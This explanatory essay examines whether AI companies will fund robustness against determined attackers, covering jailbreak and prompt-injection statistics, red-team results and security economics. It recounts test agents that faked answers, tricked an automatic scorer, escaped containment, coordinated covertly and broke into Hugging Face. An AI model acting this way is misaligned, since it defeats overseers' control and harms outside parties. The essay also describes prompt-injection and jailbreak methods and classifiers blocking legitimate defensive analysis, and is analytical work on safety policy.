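# How far companies take AI robustness: protection for ordinary users and protection against determined attackers

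## Protection for ordinary users and protection against attackers

In artificial intelligence, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working as its developer intended under unfavourable conditions. The cause may be innocent, such as a badly worded question, or it may be a person trying to make the system misbehave. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, robustness work includes reducing factual mistakes, training models to refuse dangerous requests, and building filters to catch what the training misses. The companies that sell the models pay for this work, but how far they will take it on their own is an open question that matters to any foundation or government considering funding more.

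A system meets a product-grade standard when ordinary, non-hostile customers are satisfied with its reliability. The far stricter adversarial-grade standard requires a system to withstand a skilled attacker who adapts and keeps trying, or to be reliable enough for uses in which one failure would be catastrophic. Most real systems fall between the two, and a system can be better protected against some kinds of misuse than others. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, needed about five hours to get past one model's protection against biological misuse and about ten minutes to get past its protection against other harmful requests.

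### Averages and worst cases

Average-case reliability measures how often a normal request goes wrong, while worst-case robustness measures how much money, time or skill an attacker needs to make a request go wrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model before release, gives figures of both kinds. For the average case, Anthropic sent the model a set of harmful prompts in seven languages, one message at a time, and 99.53% of the replies on its consumer site gave no help with the harm. For the worst case, it hired outside testers, and one group spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks out of the model. They found no single trick that worked across tasks and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions they got one with the help of a second, weaker model. The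 two results also describe slightly different systems, because the testers faced the extra filters that Anthropic runs in production, while the average was measured without them.

How much effort an attack takes depends on the safeguard's failure rate and on how often the attacker can try. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 1,000 tries, and each try is independent. A customer who relies on it ten times a day will see three or four failures a year, which most people would call excellent. An attacker with a script can make 1,000 tries in an afternoon. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 3,000 tries, it is about 95%.

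To hold the attacker's chance of success to 1% over 1,000 tries, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to about one in 100,000. Our customer would then see a failure roughly once in 27 years instead of a few times a year, and few customers would probably pay much extra for that.

Real attempts are not independent, and the departures run in both directions. Some targets are simply harder than others, which slows an attacker down. VentureBeat gave figures from Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, against prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. With the model operating a computer through its graphical interface, and without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Had each attempt carried an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would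 have passed 78.6% on about the eighth. The likely explanation is that the soft targets fall early and the later attempts pile up against the hard ones. (The extra safeguards brought the figure at 200 attempts down to 57.1%.)

Researchers have found that this slowing follows a regular pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes experiments with repeated attacks on many harmful prompts. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. Once most attacks succeed, that quantity is close to the failure rate. For a single prompt with a fixed chance of success per attempt, the failure rate would fall exponentially, which is much faster.

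Uneven failures lower an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker picks requests at random. Suppose the one-in-1,000 safeguard never fails on half of all harmful requests and fails once in 500 tries on the other half, so its average failure rate is unchanged. An attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 1,000 times now has about a 43% chance of success, down from 63%. An attacker who has found out which half is weak, and picks from it, has a chance of about 86%.

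An attacker can learn from failed attempts, because each refusal gives some information about where the defence is strict and where it is loose, and the next attempt can use it. If the odds of success on each try doubled after every hundred failures (an invented rate), the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within about 340 tries. Anthropic allows for such learning in one of its tests, where an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times, see which calls the safeguards blocked, and go back to an earlier point to try something else.

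Defences that do well in their designers' tests can fail against a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Most of the defences were originally reported to have a near-zero attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim), but the rate rose above 90% for most of them under adaptive attack. The designers had mostly tested against lists of old attacks, or with generic attack programs and little computing power.

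High resistance rates can mislead, even in serious tests. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts in the family of attacks that worked best against it. It still produced 1,315 replies that at least four of five AI judges rated harmful. An attacking model found them within days, without a human expert.

### Which attacker, and at what price

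A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives an unusually clear one, in which the attacker has no inside access, sends one prompt, reads one reply and stops. Attackers who adapt over several turns are outside its scope. A good score on such a test is useful evidence of protection against casual misuse, but weak evidence of protection against the attackers Nasr and colleagues had in mind, who know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power.

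Researchers differ on how much power to grant the attacker. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence works at all, and would not consider it secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, focus instead on the work factor, a term from older computer security for the effort an adversary must spend to get in. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require more effort than they are worth, which is a more modest goal than perfection. Their example is a request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One model complies at once, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Over ten attempts both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

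Price seems the better measure for most purposes, but a defence achieves little if it raises the price of only the expensive attacks, because an attacker will choose the cheapest one available. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small open model with one 14 times its size, the computation needed to succeed half the time rose 20-fold for the attack that used the most computation and less than threefold for the one that used the least.

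The other caution is that the price needed to deter attackers depends on what they stand to gain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, put the cost of breaking two of four leading models at under $300 each. That might deter a bored teenager, but it would not deter a group planning a biological attack. The standard for adversarial grade is therefore higher for requests that could do the most damage, and it rises as attackers improve. Davies says attackers have improved each time defenders made progress.

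### Whom each failure hurts

Different robustness failures harm different people, and much of the argument about who should pay to prevent them starts from that fact.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. No attacker is involved when someone asks an honest question and gets a wrong answer. The person who asked is usually the one harmed, by wasting time or making a bad decision.

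Prompt injection also harms the user, but an outsider causes the harm. Anthropic describes an email containing hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward the last month of internal messages to a given address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker does not have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

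A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who gets what they wanted when the jailbreak works. Any harm falls on third parties, such as the owners of computers the user then breaks into or, in the worst case, the victims of a weapon. Most of these people will never have bought anything from the developer.

These categories overlap. A doctor who trusts a hallucinated dose injures a patient, and a hijacked agent inside a company can leak the company's client records. Still, the incentives broadly differ. Customers who suffer from hallucinations or injected instructions can complain or switch to a competitor. The victims of a jailbreak can't put that pressure on a firm, so whether it protects them depends on what else it stands to lose.

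Protecting those strangers also inconveniences customers. Developers prevent misuse with safeguards, including refusal training, filters, monitoring and rules about who gets access. Among the most important are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. A stricter classifier tends to produce more false refusals, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A programmer can lose an hour to a false refusal and get no obvious benefit in return. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for its cyber classifiers and accepted that they would continue to block some benign work.

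Jailbreaks that matter for serious harm are mostly universal, meaning that one reusable jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. A single rude or toxic reply matters much less. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and that the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Work that makes a model more accurate for its customers will therefore also make it more useful to anyone who gets past the safeguards. This can increase the potential harm from an attack without strengthening the defences against it.

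### The funding question

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argued against relying on models to become harder to attack as they improve, which some safety researchers once expected. It pointed out that superhuman game-playing systems were still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and warned that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average performance.

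The later evidence mostly supports the warning. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources spent developing, testing and deploying them. The correlation comes from one competition and one rough measure of capability, and the conclusion about effort rests more on the testers' experience with developers than on spending data. If that conclusion is even roughly right, companies have to invest in adversarial robustness deliberately.

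Testing a defence also costs money. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people are authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming provides assurance, which is evidence that a system has a claimed property, rather than the property itself. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had excellent test scores but poor assurance, because nobody had tested them against an opponent who was trying hard. Likewise, 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak is good evidence about attackers with 74 hours to spend, but weaker evidence about those with a year.

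Every firm has a stopping point, a level of robustness beyond which it gains nothing by spending more. If that point is well below the level needed against determined attackers or where the stakes are catastrophic, an independent funder (a foundation, donor or public body that pays for safety work but doesn't sell the AI system) may be able to add protection that nobody else would buy. If firms would have gone further anyway, the funder's money may only replace theirs. The share of a grant that replaces firms' own spending is its displacement. At 80% displacement, a $1 million grant pays for $200,000 of work that would not otherwise have happened, and the funder might have done more good elsewhere.

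Displacement may differ between kinds of robustness. If it depends on who bears the harm, it should be highest for hallucination, where customers experience the errors themselves, and lowest for protection against jailbreaks whose victims never bought the product. Prompt injection is harder to place because the victim is a paying customer who may not discover the attack until the messages have been sent, if at all.

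## The case that firms stop at what customers will pay for

Long before AI chatbots were sold, economists had reasons to expect firms to spend too little on security. A company earns money only from what its buyers value and can see, and it loses money only from harm whose costs fall on it. If AI companies behave the same way, they will stop near the product-grade standard even when they could afford to go much further.

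### What buyers will pay for

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 subscribers paying $20 a month, and could make its model more reliable for $4,000 a month. The improvement is worth $10 a month to 600 subscribers. The other 400 are close to cancelling and would pay only $1 a month for it. If the company raises its price by $1, it keeps everyone but collects only $1,000 more a month. If it raises the price by $10, it gains $6,000 from the first group but loses the $8,000 that the second group was paying, because they cancel. So it leaves the improvement out, although its customers value it at $6,400 a month.

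The economist Michael Spence described the underlying problem in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A monopolist can learn from prices what quality is worth to the marginal buyer, the one closest to leaving, but not what it is worth to everyone else. The firm may therefore provide less protection than its average customer wants, or more if the customers closest to leaving are banks with strict security departments.

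The company could instead sell the better version separately, for $30. This suits digital goods, because a worse version costs almost nothing to make once the best one exists. But *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) found that a monopolist selling such tiers still invests too little in its best version, because the least keen buyer of the top tier limits what it can charge for an improvement. In the paper's model, competition lowers the best quality further, though more buyers get it. A firm has to give away any quality that a rival can match, so it earns money only on its lead over rivals.

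This assumes that buyers can recognise quality, but they mostly can't judge security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson explained the consequences using the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. There are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000.

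Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), thought the software market worked in much the same way. Buyers had no reason to believe vendors' claims about security, so they wouldn't pay extra for it, and vendors often didn't know how secure their own products were. A chatbot's customers will notice wrong answers within a week or so, but few will ever learn whether the model could withstand a skilled attacker for 70 hours.

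Independent testing should help, but Anderson warned that it matters who pays the tester. Under the old Orange Book scheme, the US government evaluated products that it was itself going to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the evaluator, which gave them a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found none satisfactory. Anthropic also hired the outside testers whose results appear in its system card.

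### Harm that falls on other people

The theories so far concern protection that would benefit the buyer. Anderson's broader rule was to expect trouble wherever the party who can protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. He took an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machine but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon. An AI company whose model could help one stranger attack another is in a similar position.

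Anderson's other example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore's explanation was that bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Countries differ in many ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that security spending achieves less when the people doing the spending don't suffer from the failures.

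According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is AI-generated sexual imagery made without the consent of the person shown, who suffers the psychological and social harm.

Even when an AI model harms paying customers, its developer may bear only part of the loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider benefits from preventing this only through the higher fees it can negotiate for a safer model. Because it captures only part of the gain, it may invest too little. Competition, however, generally led the agencies to spend more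 on safety than would have maximised the industry's combined profit. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

A firm that must compensate strangers still can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as though it were for $30,000. His larger example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe. (Shavell found the second problem milder where courts excuse anyone who took proper care, because care then removes the liability altogether.)

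Insurance doesn't fully solve this. The person with $30,000 may prefer not to buy $100,000 of cover, because 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies using AI deploy more of it than is best for society when outsiders bear part of the loss from a security breach. Harm to outsiders can therefore distort how widely a firm uses a risky system, as well as how much protection it buys.

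### A model of the stopping point

A short calculation shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a firm buys x units of protection at a cost of c each. The probability of a breach is e^(−kx), where k measures how much good each unit does, and a breach costs the firm L in lost customers, fines and damages. The firm's expected cost is then

cx + L·e^(−kx).

The firm keeps buying protection until the last unit saves exactly what it costs, which happens when kL·e^(−kx) = c. Solving for x gives the stopping point:

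x* = (1/k) ln(kL/c).

The remaining probability of a breach is c/(kL). If kL is less than c, even the first unit isn't worth buying, so the firm spends nothing, as Shavell found for injurers with very few assets.

If a breach costs society 1,000 times what it costs the firm, replacing L with 1,000L gives a socially best breach probability of c/(1,000kL). As long as the firm buys some protection, it therefore tolerates a breach probability 1,000 times the social optimum, whatever the values of c and k.

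Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit costs $1 million and halves the chance of a breach, so that k is about 0.69. If a breach would cost the firm $100 million, the firm stops after spending about $6.1 million, when the chance of a breach is 1.4%. If a breach would cost society $100 billion, the best level of spending is about $16.1 million, which reduces the chance of a breach to roughly one in 69,000. The additional $10 million would prevent about $1.4 billion in expected losses.

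That looks like an extraordinary bargain for an outside funder because, on this curve, each halving of the chance of a breach costs the same $1 million, however many came before. Tsoy used a different kind of curve, which the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb had earlier applied to security breaches, and on which further reductions get steadily more expensive. In a simple version, the chance of a breach is 1/x, where x is total spending in millions of dollars, so halving the chance requires doubling the total. With the same costs and losses as before, the firm spends $10 million and leaves a 10% chance, while society would want $316 million spent and a 0.3% chance. The firm now tolerates about 32 times the breach probability that is best for society, instead of 1,000 times, but closing the gap costs $306 million.

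### Where the model fits AI badly

The model treats k as fixed, when in practice it depends on the attackers and on the kind of fault. One of Anderson's thought experiments shows how small it might be. A program contains a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, and so has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug first. (Anderson gave 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures don't follow from his assumptions.)

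If x is the defender's hours, k in this example is one in a billion, and halving the attacker's chance would take almost 700 million hours. Anderson also noted that defenders could avoid this problem with a single repair that removes a whole class of bugs, such as a better compiler. Extra money will buy little protection against jailbreaks if they are like the million separate bugs, but it could buy a great deal if a few repairs could remove most of them.

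Attackers also adapt, so protection loses value over time. A firm has to keep spending to hold its breach probability steady, but the calculation above includes only one round of spending.

The model also assumes that the firm knows k and L. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked nearly perfect in their designers' tests, and a firm that trusts such results will usually stop too early even by its own standards. The ratio between society's loss and the firm's probably won't stay constant, because the harm from a breach can keep growing as AI systems become more capable, while Shavell's cap limits the firm's loss to what it owns. For a large AI company, the cap matters only when the harm is enormous, but that is when society most needs the adversarial-grade standard.

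The gap also looks too large because the model includes only one firm, whereas a real attacker can choose between several companies' products. Anderson and Moore compared this kind of security to a medieval city where each family guards its own stretch of wall, so the city is only as safe as its laziest family makes it. If an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's weaker model, further protection at one company will mostly send the attacker elsewhere. Society then gains much less from that company's spending than the factor of 1,000 implies, at least until its competitors improve too.

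### What customers dislike about safeguards

Protection costs customers money, and it also inconveniences them. Safeguards sometimes refuse legitimate requests, and checking an answer before releasing it delays the response. Detecting misuse spread over many conversations also requires keeping those conversations, which some customers won't accept.

The firm loses sales because of this friction. Suppose each $1 million of protection in the first example also drove away $9 million in sales. Protection would effectively cost ten times as much, and the firm would tolerate a 14% chance of a breach instead of 1.4%. Some of that extra risk is reasonable from society's point of view, because a researcher who can't get a harmless question answered is worse off.

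Anderson saw the same pressure in the software industry. Microsoft needed programmers to write applications for Windows in order to win the market, and compulsory security would have made those applications harder to write. He thought the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in a market where the first company to dominate tends to stay dominant. AI companies also want to attract programmers who build products on their models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors.

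In 2023 the researcher Aidan O'Gara estimated what it would cost to have a person read every query as a safeguard. O'Gara assumed that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who paid $20 a month, sent ten queries a day, and that a reviewer needed 15 seconds for each. Those 75 minutes of reading a month would cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15. For Google Search, O'Gara estimated that review at one cent a search would cost about $30 billion a year, roughly two-thirds of the profit O'Gara attributed to the search business. O'Gara thought a safety-minded company might pay that much, but that many firms would be unwilling or unable to.

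These figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers use safety classifiers for the first reading. Even at the time, people could have reviewed only the most suspicious 1% of queries, which would have cut O'Gara's monthly cost to between 6 and 19 cents per subscriber. The automatic filter that picks out those queries needn't be very good. If it catches only 5% of dangerous queries, someone who needs to send 100 of them has a 99.4% chance of being caught at least once. That assumes each query has an independent chance of being caught and the attacker can't find out what triggers the filter. O'Gara wanted more robustness research because attackers might well find out.

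### Conviction, reputation and fear of regulation

The main reply to this argument is that firms don't act only on the losses they expect. Some of the people who run AI companies sincerely want to prevent catastrophes. In the model, a firm that gives harm to outsiders just 1% of the weight it gives its own losses tolerates about 91 times the socially best breach probability, compared with 1,000 times if it gives that harm no weight. Anthropic's decision to let its cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 block some harmless work may reflect such concern, although a company that feared a very expensive scandal might have done the same.

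Reputation can also lead a firm to do more than its customers ask for, because a company known for safety has future profits to lose. But this works best when failures are common enough for people to learn which companies are careless. Suppose the breach probabilities in the first example are annual. The firm that stopped at 1.4% would have about an 86% chance of going ten years without a breach, and the firm at the social optimum would almost certainly have none either, so their public records would look the same for most of that time.

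Fear of regulation also raises L, since a company could lose the right to sell its product after a disaster. But new rules would probably apply to the whole industry, so each company has some reason to let the others pay to avoid them. Legal liability may add to the pressure, within the limits Shavell described.

It is hard to say how strong these motives are in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, expected competition to push firms into releasing models even when they knew outsized harm was probable. This is only one person's opinion, and the voluntary measures are some evidence against it.

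The model therefore predicts a tendency, which will be weaker in companies whose leaders care more about outsiders or expect to face regulators. The model would be hard to defend if companies with very different leaders and finances all kept spending heavily to prevent attacks that harm only strangers and that nobody could trace back to the companies.

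## The case that commercial pressure will reach determined attackers

The prediction that firms will stop early depends on how much the firm itself loses from a breach. People who expect companies to go further mostly think this loss is larger than it looks and is growing.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that substantial harm from misuse would be a huge threat to the commercial success of AI labs. Even a company that cared only about its own power would therefore probably gain from investing heavily in prevention. He also argued that large-scale cybercrime would take an enormous number of requests to a model, so society would probably notice it well before the damage became extreme, and could then restrict access to powerful models. For a company that sells such access, those restrictions could cost far more than a lawsuit. (In 2026 a government order suspended one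 model, Claude Fable 5, over a jailbreak.)

### Attackers whose victims are customers

An agent that reads email and makes payments gives a thief much more to steal than a chatbot that only answers questions, and the victim is the developer's own customer. If a developer has 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month and 2% leave after a well-publicised theft, it loses $48 million a year in revenue, perhaps many times what the thief took. Ordinary customers would then accept only an agent that withstands skilled attackers, and the product-grade standard would move towards the adversarial-grade one. Insurers might add to the pressure by charging careless firms more.

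Large buyers can also demand evidence that individual subscribers can't. A bank or a ministry can refuse to buy until its security staff have examined the product, which partly answers Anderson's worry that buyers can't tell good security from bad. But a bank's staff want to know whether the product endangers the bank, and they have little reason to check whether a stranger could use the same model to attack a hospital. A government buyer might also care about the risk to the hospital.

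Defences should also get cheaper once one firm has built them, because the first firm pays for the failed designs and its rivals can copy what worked. In the first model of the previous section, a tenfold fall in the cost of protection reduces the breach probability that the firm tolerates from 1.4% to 0.14%. But the socially best probability also falls tenfold, so the probability the firm tolerates is still 1,000 times too high. That ratio will shrink only if the firm's own loss from a breach rises relative to society's. An incident in July 2026 is the best evidence so far that the firm's loss can rise suddenly.

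### The Hugging Face incident

That month, AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products to measure the most they could do. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month, but an internal research prototype carried out most of the break-in.

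In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the first signs to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity knocked out the internal service on 4 July. OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of the service. The company shut it down, added new restrictions and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

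Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but could not identify the model behind it. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which failed.

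OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, it found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. A week later, it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent a combined six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt, who had written about labs' incentives in 2023, says in a summary of the findings (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a way to fake answers to the test within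 hours. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting the fakes. OpenAI had at first described the attack as a hunt for the test's solutions.

In July OpenAI said its main lesson was that security and safety need to keep pace with what models can do. In August it concluded more specifically that developers should never rely on a single control and need several independent ones to prevent, detect and limit an attack. It admitted that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is OpenAI's own, because its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the quality of its safeguards and its planned repairs from their review.

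### Spending and staffing afterwards

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that companies have had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security since the incident. It compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety work and so to fewer visible failures. Awareness then fades and effort falls. The post gives no spending figures to support its claim about the incident, but OpenAI has published a few.

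OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered, or about $20 million for every $100 million of monitored computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for it. Experts quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, estimated that the computing used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

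These are large sacrifices for a company to make after an incident that did no damage to its customers' data, but it is unclear whether the incident caused them. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 7 August it had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, which already committed it to pausing at that level. Some of the work also began earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the disclosure, describes how the company suspended internal access to another model after it misbehaved, then added monitoring before restoring limited access.

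The evidence on staffing is less clear, because neither of two reported episodes shows whether OpenAI now employs more or fewer people on safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders of this work all reported to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost their job in that change. In October, however, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covered a public dispute over the dismissal of safety staff who had helped investigate the hack.

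The technical work continued into the autumn. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline environments for training and testing, and how the company had its strongest models try to break out of them. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

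Other companies' behaviour also matters, because an attacker can choose the weakest product. Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down. Corporate buyers were paying attention. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), and it was available to companies running AI agents. It is unclear whether any of these buyers changed what they bought.

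### A failure of containment

In this incident, OpenAI had deliberately removed the protections that its customers' requests pass through, and the agents then escaped from their test environment. There was no jailbreak or outside attacker. The break-in is therefore little evidence of how well those protections would resist a determined attacker.

OpenAI reported that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they were tested with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also found that an optional second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These preliminary results are encouraging about preventing accidents, but they come from tests in which nobody wanted the model to break in. A criminal customer would be trying to get past the same protections.

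Most of the new spending has also gone into research systems. Some of it could help customers, because OpenAI plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified messages from other agents, a problem close to prompt injection. But making a training environment more secure does not stop a paying user from jailbreaking the finished product.

The incident gave some customers a reason to want looser safeguards. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which Forlini identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, the models' filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to an open Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Developers can respond by giving trusted defenders special access, as OpenAI then did for Hugging Face, but they could also win back such customers by refusing fewer requests.

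The incident does support the optimists on one point, since OpenAI faced heavy consequences even though the victim had no part in the test. But Hugging Face had good records, which included a name from OpenAI's internal systems. If a customer had misused a model to carry out the same attack, the public might never have learned whose model it was, and the developer would have had much less to fear.

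### When the first incident is the catastrophe

Pressure that follows visible incidents works best when small incidents are common and resemble the large ones. If a type of misuse produces 99 visible small incidents for every catastrophe, in random order, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 1%. If small incidents and catastrophes are equally common, the chance is 50%.

Cybercrime is probably closer to the first case, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that society would notice it in time. A biological attack could be closer to the second, because it needs far fewer requests and may not be preceded by smaller attacks. Greenblatt doubted that AI help made a catastrophic biological attack much more likely, but acknowledged that many people who knew more than he did were worried. If they are right, commercial pressure could come too late where it matters most. *When is AI safety research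 harmful* adds that companies with no past catastrophes to learn from may underestimate even the danger to themselves.

The forum post acknowledges a similar limit. Its thermostat works only until AI systems are capable of taking over, because after that a failure may leave nobody able to correct it. The thermostat also responds only to the failures people see, so a model that merely appeared well behaved would lower safety spending without lowering the danger. The post also suggests that preventing small incidents now might do slight harm by removing warnings that could lead to a treaty. Relying on such warnings is risky. OpenAI carried on testing after warnings in May and June, and the next public failure might be too small to prompt action or too large to survive.

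### Telling a lasting change from a temporary one

Four months of work is too short a record to show whether OpenAI's stopping point has moved. If the monitoring still covers as much in late 2027, when the publicity has faded and rivals are competing on price, that would be a useful sign that it has. The 20% figure alone would be a poor guide, because better methods could lower it without weakening the protection.

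OpenAI's new rules tell staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A published count of alerts and pauses would show whether a warning like the one on 27 June now stops a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The commitment would be more convincing if the company delayed a valuable run over inadequate documentation when no incident was in the news.

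In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also calls on governments to require AI developers, and the businesses that run and use their models, to secure the systems they control. A company would have less need for such a law if it were confident that customers would force its rivals to secure their systems, though OpenAI may simply want its rivals to bear the same costs.

The most direct evidence would come from testing the products. If commercial pressure is making companies defend against determined attackers, testers such as AISI's should need much longer than ten minutes to get past a model's weaker protections, including at companies that have had no embarrassing incident of their own.

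## The case for spending independent money on something else

A foundation's money might protect more people if it went towards catching attackers or campaigning for regulation than if it paid for more robustness research, even if companies stop well short of the adversarial-grade standard. Some researchers also doubt that the most determined attackers are worth defending against at all.

### Catching users instead of perfecting refusals

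A developer that can't make its model refuse every dangerous request may still be able to catch the people making those requests. Greenblatt outlined a plan for this in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. The developer would first remove the most sensitive biology from its main model's training data. Customers who needed that knowledge could show a passport and use a separate model at perhaps five times the usual price. Several AI monitors would score each exchange, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it found seeking a biological weapon and report them to the FBI.

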